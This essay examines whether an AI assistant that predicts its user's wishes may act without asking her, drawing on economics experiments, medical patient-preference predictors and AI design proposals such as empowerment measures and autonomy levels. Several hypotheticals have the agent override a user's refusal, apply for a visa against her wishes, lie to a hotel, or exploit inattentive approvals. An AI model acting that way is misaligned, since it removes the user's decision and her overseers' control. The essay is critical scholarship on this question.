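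These percentages don't establish a value for v, because none of the experiments shows that a share measured on a $20 prize carries over to holidays, or that Alice would give up that share again for each of the twenty small bookings within one trip. If the share did carry over, 8% to 15% of the value of a £400 trip would make her say worth £32 to £60, and a question that takes her ten seconds would nearly always be worthwhile.

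### What people say they want from AI

The recent evidence about AI assistants is weaker on this point, because it records what people say and how they rate conversations, not what they will pay to keep a decision. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI model should behave. The question didn't mention delegation, so those who wrote about who should decide did so unprompted. The answers date from late 2023, before agents that could make payments and bookings were widely available.

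Of the respondents, 18% objected to AI that influences its users, mainly because they thought AI should "leave the decision to the human" or because they feared bias. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count the two reasons separately, so the share who asked to make their own decisions could be well below 18%. That share could also understate how many people care about deciding for themselves, because the answers averaged only 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

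Respondents differed in what they wanted from an assistant that knows them. About 12% asked for some kind of customisation, and one respondent wanted the AI to know what they did online so that it would suggest only suitable things. About 1% explicitly rejected personalisation. People also often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it may do when asked, which suggests that some would accept an agent that decides for them if they had told it to.

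Some of those who wanted to decide for themselves may have expected the AI to be wrong. Nearly half of all respondents asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else, and many wanted the model to admit when it was unsure. The survey did not remove this motive, as the second part of the experiment by Bartling and colleagues did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale connect the answers to an earlier meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that people prefer systems that advise over systems that act. The meta-analysis also found that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves the outcome, which is harder to explain as a fear of mistakes.

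In the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues analysed in 2026, users gave above-average ratings to answers that risked taking over their judgement, which suggests the opposite wish. The two findings are compatible, because a person can believe that AI should leave decisions to humans and still want someone to tell her at midnight whether to text her ex. In the calculation, v can be high when she thinks about assistants in general and low when she is upset, and Rob would have to decide which value to act on.

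### Why valuing control doesn't make it valuable

When economists say that people value decision rights "intrinsically", they mean that people will pay more for them than the payoffs can explain. That is a fact about what people value, but people can want something for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value. Some people would pay extra for a lottery ticket with their birthday on it, though the odds are the same. An experiment could measure that premium, but it wouldn't show that the number is valuable in itself. Unwillingness to pay doesn't show that something lacks value either. A dictator's contented subjects might pay nothing for a vote, but Pettit would not conclude that a vote would be worth nothing to them.

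In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that the comparison fails, because "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring. Moore was right about the words, but what people desire could still be evidence of what is worth desiring. If people keep paying for control after experimenters have removed the other reasons to want it, they may be responding to its real value. But they may also be following a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, where giving up control usually has drawbacks, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

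Some philosophers think that something is good for a person if she wants it for itself, at least after reflection. On this view, v measures the value of having a say. Of the 69 people in the quiz experiment, 18 would pay for a say and 6 would pay to avoid one. Rob would then owe the 18 a say, and would do the 6 a favour by taking theirs away.

Others will think that this gets the case of the borrowed book backwards. The colleague resents what happened because he believes he had a claim to be asked, whereas on the preference view he has that claim only because he minds. If someone asks why he is annoyed, he will probably say that it is his book, not that he has an unsatisfied taste for being asked. A man who resents anyone sitting in his favourite chair at the public library without asking him may mind just as much, but few people would think that they had to ask. A second colleague may have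 had so many books taken over the years that she no longer minds, but these critics would say she still has a claim to be asked because the books are hers.

A defender of preference satisfaction can try to explain these differences by the effects of everyone following a rule. People generally get more of what they want if everybody asks before borrowing and nobody has to ask before sitting down. This explanation works well for people who must guess what others mind, since a rule saves them from guessing wrongly. But an infallible Rob never guesses, so it has no use for the rule in any particular case. If it needed the second colleague's book for an afternoon, and nobody else would learn from its example, it would take the book without asking.

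## The case of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Rob could still have asked the colleague for her book, but doctors often have to decide for people who can't answer. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when an important one is due, for example because of a stroke or delirium.

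Such cases lack much of what complicates Alice's case. A patient who won't wake in time to decide has already lost her power to refuse, so deciding for her doesn't take it away. She also says nothing that anyone could reinterpret. The remaining questions are how accurately other people, or a program, can tell what she would have chosen, and what an accurate answer entitles them to do.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home one morning. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

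### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In medical ethics, doctors and families should apply three standards in order. If the patient has said what treatment she wants, ideally in an advance directive (a document she wrote while she could still decide), they should follow that. If she hasn't, they should use substituted judgement, which means making the decision she would have made. If they know too little about her to do that, they should act in her best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

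*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to make the same decision. Better predictions help only to answer the question. Someone could predict the patient's choice perfectly and still have to explain why her doctors should have to follow it.

A surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes how researchers measure surrogates' accuracy. They ask patients whether they would want, say, a ventilator in an imagined situation, such as a coma several months after a major stroke, and then ask each patient's surrogate to guess the answer. A review of 16 such studies covered 151 situations and 19,526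 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates.

Surrogates incorrectly guessed patients' treatment preferences about a third of the time. According to Earp and colleagues, they do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is when the patient's own view matters most. Many surrogates also find the task distressing and keep doubting whether they chose correctly.

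### A predictor built from other people's answers

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would estimate which treatment a patient would most likely prefer from her characteristics and from data on what similar people want, much as online stores recommend products based on what similar customers bought. The data would come from a large survey asking people about characteristics such as age, religion and education, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. If a 65-year-old woman with advanced cancer then developed a chest infection and couldn't speak for herself, the predictor would estimate whether she would want intensive care from the answers of similar women.

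Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. They differ in how easily someone can set the prediction aside:

| Role | What happens to the prediction | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion aid | Surrogates and doctors consider it along with everything else | Surrogates and doctors, as they see fit |
| Weak default | It guides the decision unless someone objects | The surrogate, by objecting |
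| Strong default | Everyone follows it unless there is a compelling reason not to | Only someone who can show that it probably conflicts with the patient's values |

Suppose the predictor concluded that S would want the tube feeding to stop, but her mother, who was her surrogate, disagreed. Under a weak default, her mother could keep the feeding going by saying no, but under a strong default she would have to show that the prediction was wrong about S, which is hard when it is based on a survey of thousands of people.

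Surrogates seem to want more power than that. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her preferences. Hubbard and Greenblum argued in 2020 that algorithms should replace families as decision-makers if the algorithms turned out to be more accurate and less biased. But patients may want their families to decide even if an algorithm would be more accurate. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

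### A predictor built from the patient's own words

Critics objected that the first predictor treats S as a typical woman in her twenties. Even if most such women would refuse tube feeding, S may have had her own reasons to want it. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, a large language model trained further on material by or about a single patient. They compare the result to a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question about the treatment the patient would want.

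The training material could include a patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctor. While she was well, she could also answer questions about imagined illnesses, or play a game in which she had to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. After she lost the ability to decide, her family's answers could fill some of the gaps. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more often than on, say, her shopping history.

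The model would also be used to predict how strongly she held her preferences and how much she would want her family involved. An answer such as "she would probably refuse, but she would mind much more if her sister had no say" might help S's relatives more than a yes or no. Earp and colleagues want use of the model to be voluntary and, at least at first, want whoever has legal authority to keep making the decisions.

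### What the accuracy figures measure

Nobody has yet fully tested a predictor of this kind. The closest is a prototype by Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, which uses other machine-learning methods. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, one used data of the kind hospitals keep, and one used richer information about the person's preferences.

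All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The best averaged 70.6% accuracy over five rounds in which the researchers trained it on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. That is similar to or slightly better than the usual estimates for surrogates, but still wrong about three times in ten. The score also depends on how evenly people are divided. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that predicted yes for everybody would be right 65% of the time. The models also predicted the answer to only one yes-or-no question, which is much simpler than deciding what to do about S.

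In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hope for better results from language models. They point to a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model scored about 85%, and they say a medical version that matched this would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is the model's agreement with each person's answers divided by that person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later, so it can't be compared directly with surrogates' accuracy. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would have got 0.85 × 80% = 68% right, roughly what surrogates manage. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) adds that the model was given the whole interview when it answered,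 whereas the proposed predictor would be trained on years of a patient's writing.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any predictor can be tested. In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, Kim (2014) puts the reliability of people's preferences about future treatment at 60% to 80%, and argues that nobody could validate a predictor beyond that. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to foresee. A program with an exact record of what S said last spring could therefore be wrong about what she would say now.

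Some stated preferences also rest on mistakes. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated* analysed answers from 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the same Swiss survey programme. People who overestimated survival rates were more likely to want resuscitation. A predictor could be scored as fully accurate for reproducing their answers, and doctors who followed it would then resuscitate people who might have refused if they had known the real rates.

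A larger gap remains because everyone in these tests could answer. Researchers can check a guess about a healthy person by asking her, but they can't ask S. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer afterwards doesn't settle what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues accept this in their reply. They suggest also testing people shortly before they are likely to lose the ability to decide, but think some uncertainty is unavoidable, whoever or whatever makes the prediction.

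That is a fair defence against people who would rather trust a relative, since the relative's guess is just as hard to check. But the same difficulty means that the test of the infallible Rob has no counterpart in intensive care. Even if a program always predicted correctly what S would have chosen, no doctor could ever have grounds for believing that it did. The question isn't pressing yet, because no hospital had adopted such a predictor when *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field, 18 years after the idea first appeared.

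### Reasons, and wishes about being predicted

Some critics would object even to a perfect predictor. They argue that respecting a patient means deciding for the reasons she would have had, and that software can't appreciate reasons. Earp and colleagues (2024) answer that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If S's husband correctly reports from a recent conversation that she wouldn't want tube feeding, hardly anyone would say he disrespected her just because he didn't know her reasons.

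The example helps them less than it seems to. S's husband is passing on something she told him, whereas the predictor infers something she may never have said. We usually accept a message without asking for the sender's reasons, but we ask how someone arrived at a guess. The reply is stronger when applied to relatives who are also guessing, because they often can't explain their guesses any better than the software can.

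A language model can at least produce something that looks like a reason. In the 2026 reply's hypothetical example, a predictor cites a 1990 email in which a patient called John told a friend he would never want to be kept alive in the state the friend's father was in after a stroke. John's family could then judge how much weight to give that email.

Marchegiani would ask why the family needs the predictor if they have the email. She argues that if a patient's records contain evidence of what he wanted, the family should read it along with its date and the rest of the conversation, which training removes. If the records contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns in what other people write but still answers in the patient's voice. She proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, leaving the family to interpret them.

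Her dilemma works well for statements like John's but less well for weak clues, such as a hundred remarks about independence, privacy and hospitals, none of them about tube feeding. A model might learn more from all these remarks together than a tired family could from reading them one by one. But the family would find it very hard to check the model's conclusion, so they would have to take it on trust.

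Patients may also have wishes about how others predict their preferences. The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised this as an objection to the first predictor, and it applies to the personalised one too. Someone might hate the thought of doctors working out her last wishes from her age and income, or from what she posted online at nineteen. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the predictor in advance or choose what goes into it. For patients who never said whether they wanted it used, Earp and colleagues describe several options, from asking the family to not using the predictor, but don't choose between them.

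Their model might be able to infer these wishes too, but that wouldn't amount to permission, because the software would have to read S's emails before it could conclude from them that she wouldn't have minded it doing so.

### An advance directive as a decision

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons to prefer an advance directive to even a very accurate prediction. The first is that a directive is usually better evidence, because it records a preference the patient formed and expressed. If that were the only reason, a good enough predictor could overcome it.

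The second reason comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that "advance directives are *performative*, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement does something as well as conveying information. When a woman signs a will leaving her house to her nephew, she is giving him the house, not just telling the court who she would like to have it. Even if everyone who knew her agreed that by the end of her life she would have preferred her niece, the nephew would still get the house unless she had changed the will.

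Suppose S had signed a directive three years ago refusing tube feeding, and a predictor trained on her more recent emails gave a 90% chance that she would want it now. If the directive is only evidence of what she wants, it is rather old, and her doctors should probably follow the prediction. If it is a decision, the emails matter only as far as they show that she had revoked it or never meant it to cover a case like this. Earp and colleagues intend the predictor for cases where there is no directive or it doesn't settle the matter, and they don't suggest overruling directives. But they count it as an advantage that a predictor can be more up to date, and if a directive is only evidence, it is hard to say why that advantage shouldn't also apply when there is one.

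People who think refusals matter only for their results can explain part of this. They can say that people want to be able to rely on their directives, and that nobody would bother to write one if doctors followed it only when it matched the software's prediction. That supports a firm rule in favour of directives, but not the further claim that the doctors would wrong S herself by ignoring hers if the prediction was right and nobody ever heard about it.

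The more practical objection is that directives often fail. Many people never write one, and those that exist can be vague or not cover what has happened. The 2026 reply cites a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance influences decisions at the end of life or makes patients more likely to get the care they want. Funer and Hempeler concede that the record is mixed, but think better digital tools could help. A directive also carries less authority if the person didn't understand what she was signing. Buchanan and Brock had informed choices in mind, and someone who requests resuscitation because she learned from television that it usually works hasn't made one. These failures limit how many cases directives can settle, but a clear and informed directive is still more than evidence of the patient's preferences.

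Both sides like the idea of having the predictor draft a directive while the patient is still well. She could read, correct and sign the draft, which would make the prediction her own decision, so this is a form of deferring to her. People may still sign whatever is in front of them, and Funer and Hempeler warn that such software could nudge users towards particular choices. Even so, the patient would have had a chance to reject parts of the draft.

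### What Earp and colleagues concede

Earp and colleagues accept much of the criticism. In a 2025 commentary, which Funer and Hempeler quote, they agreed that respect for autonomy is "not simply reducible to mere preference satisfaction". They described it as a spectrum on which a patient's own decisions rank above presumed preferences, which are all their predictor can supply. So even the people who most want to build the predictor claim only that an accurate prediction is better than the current quarrel between S's husband and her parents, not that it is as good as a patient's own decision.

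The 2026 reply also says that the predictor should identify the treatment that fits S's deeper values, rather than predict what she would have chosen, since she might have chosen out of panic or weakness of will. This is very close to what David Enoch calls non-alienation, and the reply and Enoch use the same example of an unconscious patient who fears needles. It is a sensible aim when the patient can't make a decision.

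However, aiming to predict deeper values makes the accuracy figures harder to use. Starke and colleagues compared predictions with what people said they would choose. A predictor of deeper values should sometimes disagree with those answers, and this test would count the disagreements as errors. The predictor's defenders could also explain away real mistakes by saying that the patient's answer came from fear. The worst result for an unconscious patient is a bad guess, but the same aim would give doctors a reason to set aside what a conscious patient was telling them.

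### What doctors worry about

A doctor in a German survey raised the same issue from the other side, writing that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate". In the survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine read about an imagined hospital program that predicts what patients would want when there is no valid directive. They were generally hesitant about the program but didn't reject it.

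Nearly all of them also described the benefits and risks in their own words. The benefit they mentioned most often was speed (122 doctors), followed by greater objectivity (88). When describing risks, 146 doctors mentioned a loss of humanity in how decisions are made, about three times as many as the 46 who mentioned wrong predictions. Fifty-five feared that doctors would rely on the program too much.

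That doesn't show that the doctors would object to a program that was always right. Many of the comments that Benzinger and colleagues filed under dehumanisation were also about accuracy, such as the complaint that statistics capture the average patient and miss the individual. The number of mentions is also a poor measure of how strongly anyone felt. The doctors were judging a short description of a product that didn't exist, and nobody asked the patients.

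Some comments went beyond accuracy. One doctor valued ethics meetings because they make staff and family stop and think about whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. A program that gave the right answer in two seconds would remove that pause. Another pointed out that healthy people often can't imagine living with a severe disability, while many disabled people report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would make the same mistake about patients in intensive care, who would be the least able to correct it.

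### When the person can answer

Predictors look promising in medicine largely because the alternatives are poor. When a patient can't speak and relatives are right about two thirds of the time, a program that is right 70% of the time is worth considering. But it would not justify failing to ask a patient who is awake. Wilkinson and colleagues note that if an adult who is able to decide turns down a heart transplant, doctors would ordinarily be wrong to go ahead, however much good it would do. A prediction that she would have accepted doesn't change that, because the prediction is only a substitute for her answer.

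Predicting what patients would want may therefore work well when they can't decide, yet be a poor substitute for asking someone who can. Alice can answer for herself, so Rob's company would miss the point if it cited the medical research to show that software can infer what people want better than their spouses can. If Rob books without asking her, it has to predict her answer only because it didn't ask.

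Some of the medical case also applies to people who are well, because they can be unreachable for a few hours. Suppose Alice is on a plane when the airline cancels her connection, and the last seat that would get her to her father's birthday is about to be sold. Rob can't ask her, and she would lose the seat if he waited, so what she would have wanted is a good guide. If seats will still be available when she lands, Rob should wait and ask her, just as doctors should wait when a delirious patient will probably be lucid tomorrow and the treatment isn't urgent.

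Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which the patient can speak but may not yet be able to decide fully for herself. It is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant although her doctors thought she would otherwise die within months. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at eighteen she said she was glad. Suppose a predictor had foreseen this while she was still refusing. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a forecast could help adults judge a child's best interests, but couldn't count as substituted judgement, because the child has never had the mature preferences it describes. They also warn that some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Many people who receive a new heart will be glad to be alive, including some who were operated on against their will, so a forecast of gratitude is weak evidence that overriding them was right.

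None of this proves that Alice's own answer would matter if Rob were infallible. Doctors developed their ranking of standards under conditions where every prediction is uncertain, so someone who cares only about results can say that the ranking reflects that uncertainty. Only Buchanan and Brock's argument doesn't depend on it. If they are right that deciding is something a person does, and more than a sign of what she prefers, then Alice hasn't decided about Porto even if Rob knows exactly what she would say.

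## What each view asks of AI systems that act for users

If deciding is something Alice does, Rob can't do it for her by predicting better, and a developer who wants her to decide has to change how Rob behaves before and after it books. The views disagree about what to change. Someone who thinks refusals matter only for their results would have Rob ask only when her answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Someone who thinks some decisions are Alice's own would have Rob always ask about those. A follower of Pettit would give her powers that work whatever Rob concludes, such as cutting off its access to her money, moving to another assistant or appealing to a third party. And if people form their preferences by choosing, Rob should show her options and arguments and leave the choice to her.

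| Design | Does it prevent pre-emption? | Reinterpretation? | Shaping? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when it pays | Only where Rob is unsure | No | No | Mistakes where Rob is sure and wrong |
| Always ask in reserved matters | Yes, in those matters | Yes, if her answer is final | No | Interruptions and missed fares |
| Powers that don't depend on Rob | No, but she can undo it | Yes, once she uses them | Partly | Refundable fares and outside checks |
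| Options and arguments only | Yes | Yes | No, and it may make shaping easier | Her time |

### Alice's trips under the four designs

A Rob that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption is the least trouble for Alice. It books her usual seat on the nine o'clock train without asking and checks with her about the trips it can't predict. One weakness of this design is overconfidence, as the off-switch game showed. Another is Alice's inattention. If she approves everything without reading it, Rob learns nothing from her answers and stops asking. Rob can also weigh her refusal against its records, unless a developer adds a rule that a refusal always ends the matter. The developer could even defend that rule by its results, since Rob may badly misjudge someone whose reasons it can't represent.

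Alice's list of reserved matters might include every trip that involves her father and anything over £300. Rob then asks her about these even when it is certain of the answer. Some cases are unclear, such as a flight that costs £280 plus £40 for a suitcase, or a conference that happens to be in her father's town. If Rob settles these cases by inferring what she meant, it regains some of the discretion that the list took away. A spending limit that her bank enforces leaves less to interpret than a phrase like "important trips", but it is a cruder guide to what she cares about.

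If Alice has powers of her own, Rob can still buy a ticket to Porto at two in the morning, but she can undo the purchase. Being able to undo it costs money. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs £120, a refundable one costs £160, and she would want to cancel one booking in twenty. She would lose an average of £6 a trip to cancellations with the non-refundable ticket, while the refundable one would cost her £40 extra every time. Anyone who counts only results would buy the non-refundable ticket. A republican might pay the extra £40 so that she can cancel or, more sensibly, look for an airline that will hold the fare until morning.

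Alice also needs more than a delete button to be able to leave Rob. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) raises the worry that assistants can deliberately increase people's reliance on the products they connect with. Its main proposal is that assistants should be loyal in the way doctors and lawyers are supposed to be. Developers would remove conflicts of interest where they can and clearly disclose the rest, so Rob could not secretly favour hotels that pay its maker a commission. I think this loyalty is worth having, but a perfectly loyal Rob is still what Pettit would call a kind master. Alice also can't tell whether Rob is loyal unless she can compare its choices with somebody else's, so loyalty requires some of the same outside powers.

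When Rob only shows options and arguments, it never acts, so it can't pre-empt or override her. But it still decides what she sees. If a city has 4,000 hotels and Rob shows her three, she has a real choice among those three, but Rob has already rejected the other 3,997. Nobody could use an assistant that showed all 4,000, so the best she can hope for is a way to look beyond the shortlist, such as sorting the hotels herself or asking for the strongest case against Rob's favourite. This approach also takes the most time. If a trip involves twenty small bookings and each takes her five minutes, she spends an hour and forty minutes on them. She may find that worthwhile for her parents' anniversary trip but absurd for a sales meeting.

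### The capability model of assistance

Other proposals change what Rob aims at rather than when it acts. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) want a definition of assistance that doesn't reduce a person's good to a single number. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be.

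In their model, Q is the set of ways of living open to a person, given their resources, their abilities and the society around them. A function v scores each of these ways on each of the person's considered goals, separately. A way of living is maximal if no other available one does at least as well on every goal and better on one. London and Heidari then set two conditions that any interaction has to meet to be permissible. It must leave the person at least one way of living above a basic minimum in matters such as health, bodily integrity and practical reason. And it must not take away the best lives they could have led by their own lights:

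for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b)

M(Q, v) is the set of maximal ways of living before the interaction, Q′ is what remains open afterwards, and ≥ must hold for every goal.

The model is about lives, but a choice of holiday shows how it works. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for saving money and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 9. Neither beats the other. If Rob buys a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon and Alice can't afford both trips, none of her remaining options matches Barcelona's 9 for architecture, so Rob has broken the condition. An agent that had reduced each city to a single score might have seen nothing wrong. Now suppose Barcelona scores 8 and 9. It beats Lisbon, and if it beats everywhere else too, Rob could close off every other city and still meet the condition. The condition therefore stops Rob from making Alice's hard choices for her, but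 not her easy ones. Anyone who thinks the choice itself belongs to Alice will object to Rob making even the easy ones.

London and Heidari's account of paternalism partly answers the objection. A woman deep in conversation boards the wrong train, and her friend pulls her off it. Drawing on the philosopher Alan Goldman, they hold that the friend may do this only if four conditions are met: he knows what she would choose given her considered values, she is unaware of some fact that would change her choice, he has no way to tell her in time, and his action burdens her no more than the mistake would have. An infallible Rob does very well on the first condition, but it can nearly always send Alice a message, so it fails the third however accurate it becomes, which rules out Madeira after she has refused.

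London and Heidari accept that unjustified paternalism over an insignificant choice may break neither of their two conditions, and by their standards much of what Rob does is insignificant. They count a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for the phone as only a weak benefit, whereas software that helps an older person keep shopping and cooking for herself may confer a meaningful one. They also treat v as fixed, so their model cannot represent Rob changing it. They describe domination as using power over someone to advance one's own goals without regard for that person's goals. By that description, a Rob that faithfully followed Alice's goals would not dominate her, yet this is the case that worries Pettit.

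### Norms that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference matching as a general aim and would replace it with standards that suit a system's social role. A narrow tool would have to meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on these standards.

People already judge human assistants this way. A good secretary doesn't forge her employer's signature, even on a letter he would certainly have signed. Signing for him isn't part of her job, however well she predicts his wishes. A norm like this can protect his ability to refuse without anyone having to decide how much that ability is worth, and it doesn't weaken as predictions improve.

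Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate what people want overall from what they think a norm should be, and complain that current training methods confuse the two. Alice might be delighted if Rob got her a better hotel room by falsely saying she was on her honeymoon, but still think that assistants shouldn't lie to hotels. She would give the result five stars if a developer asked her to rate it, but if asked what rule assistants should follow, she would say they shouldn't lie, which is probably the answer other people could accept.

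The obvious difficulty is who takes part in the negotiation. Airlines, hotels and software companies would all benefit from a norm that lets assistants booking travel treat silence as a yes. Even a fair negotiation could produce rules that don't suit Alice. Many human assistants book without asking, so a norm modelled on them would permit a lot of pre-emption. I find it harder to imagine anyone agreeing that a good assistant books a trip her employer has just turned down.

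### Keeping a person's options open

Rob could also stop trying to work out what Alice wants, and simply try to keep as many outcomes as possible within her reach. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave computer scientists a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state of the world, A is the person's action, and S′ is the later state. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures in bits how much knowing the person's action tells someone about the later state. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) over the person's actions, so the measure depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Eight reachable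 states give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

If Alice goes to Porto whatever she does, she has zero bits of empowerment over her holiday, even if she would have chosen Porto. Empowerment therefore captures a loss that preference satisfaction misses. It also falls when a cancel button is unreliable. A button that always works gives her two reachable results, or 1 bit, while one that works only half the time, at random, gives her about 0.32 bits. Because empowerment doesn't depend on her tastes, Rob can't raise it by making her easier to please.

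Early versions were hard to compute outside very small environments. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate a similar quantity from observed behaviour. Their agent outperformed earlier methods in a grid world with obstacles, and they extended the method to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The humans in these tests were simulated.

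Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues tested the idea with real people in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained a programming assistant to fill in the predictable parts of code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. For Alice, the equivalent would be a Rob that fills in her passport number and stops at the choice of hotel. That seems a good division of labour to me, though a study of 18 programmers can't show that it would work for travel.

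Empowering one person can leave others worse off. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues put several simulated people in a grid world and had an agent maximise the empowerment of one of them. The others could lose both influence and rewards. Maximising everyone's empowerment together reduced the problem, but the person the agent was meant to help then did less well. Similarly, if Rob keeps four hotels on hold so that Alice can decide on the day, Ben may be unable to plan anything.

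Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham address some of this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their measure covers many people, gives extra weight to those with little power, and depends on which of a wide variety of goals people could reach given their limited rationality and the norms around them. On a measure like this, a cancellation page that Alice could never find would add little to her power. They also have the agent maximise the measure only softly, because pushing any imperfect measure to its limit is risky. After working through small model situations, they cautiously conclude that such an aim might be safer than direct utility maximisation.

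An agent that tries to keep a user's options open may still override her refusal. Suppose Alice can choose among four destinations without an American visa and eight with one. Rob proposes to apply, and she says no because she doesn't want to hand over her fingerprints. Her empowerment is 2 bits if Rob obeys and 3 bits if it applies anyway. A defender can reply that ignoring her answers makes them useless, which also lowers her empowerment, so an agent that looks ahead will mostly obey. That is probably right, but Rob would then obey because obedience usually keeps her empowerment high, and it could still apply for the visa against her wishes.

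Commitments cause the same difficulty, because people who marry or sign a lease give up options on purpose. An agent that protected Alice's options against her own decisions would be deciding for her how much options are worth. The basic measure also scores eight dreadful hotels the same as eight good ones, so if Rob followed only this measure, he might give her choices that nobody would want.

### Whether Alice can use the power she has

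Alice's right to reject a booking might do her no good in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. The paper treats that role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step.

| Level | Alice's role | What she can do about a hotel in Porto |
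|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the trip and choose the hotel, with help from Rob when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit Rob's plan, or take over the booking at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Pause Rob and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject when Rob is stuck or the step is consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Read a log, or shut Rob down |

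At the fifth level, an off-switch is nearly useless to Alice, although it sounds like the strongest power in the table. Shutting Rob down prevents his next booking but doesn't undo the last one. For something like a non-refundable ticket, being able to say no beforehand is more useful to her.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies, such as government institutes or non-profit organisations, certify the highest level at which an agent operates. A republican should like this, because the check doesn't depend on the company's word. The test they sketch for assigning levels is less suitable, because it doesn't measure how much say Alice has when the agent can succeed without her. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more help from a user until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone is rated level 5, so an infallible Rob would be rated level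 5 even if its maker had built it to ask about everything.

Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from approving whatever an agent proposes. They worry that users who have lost interest will approve things they didn't intend to, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved. Older research on automation gives some support for this concern. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mostly of medical software, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People can also get used to ignoring warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported in 2006 that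 doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, though many of those alerts were not worth heeding.

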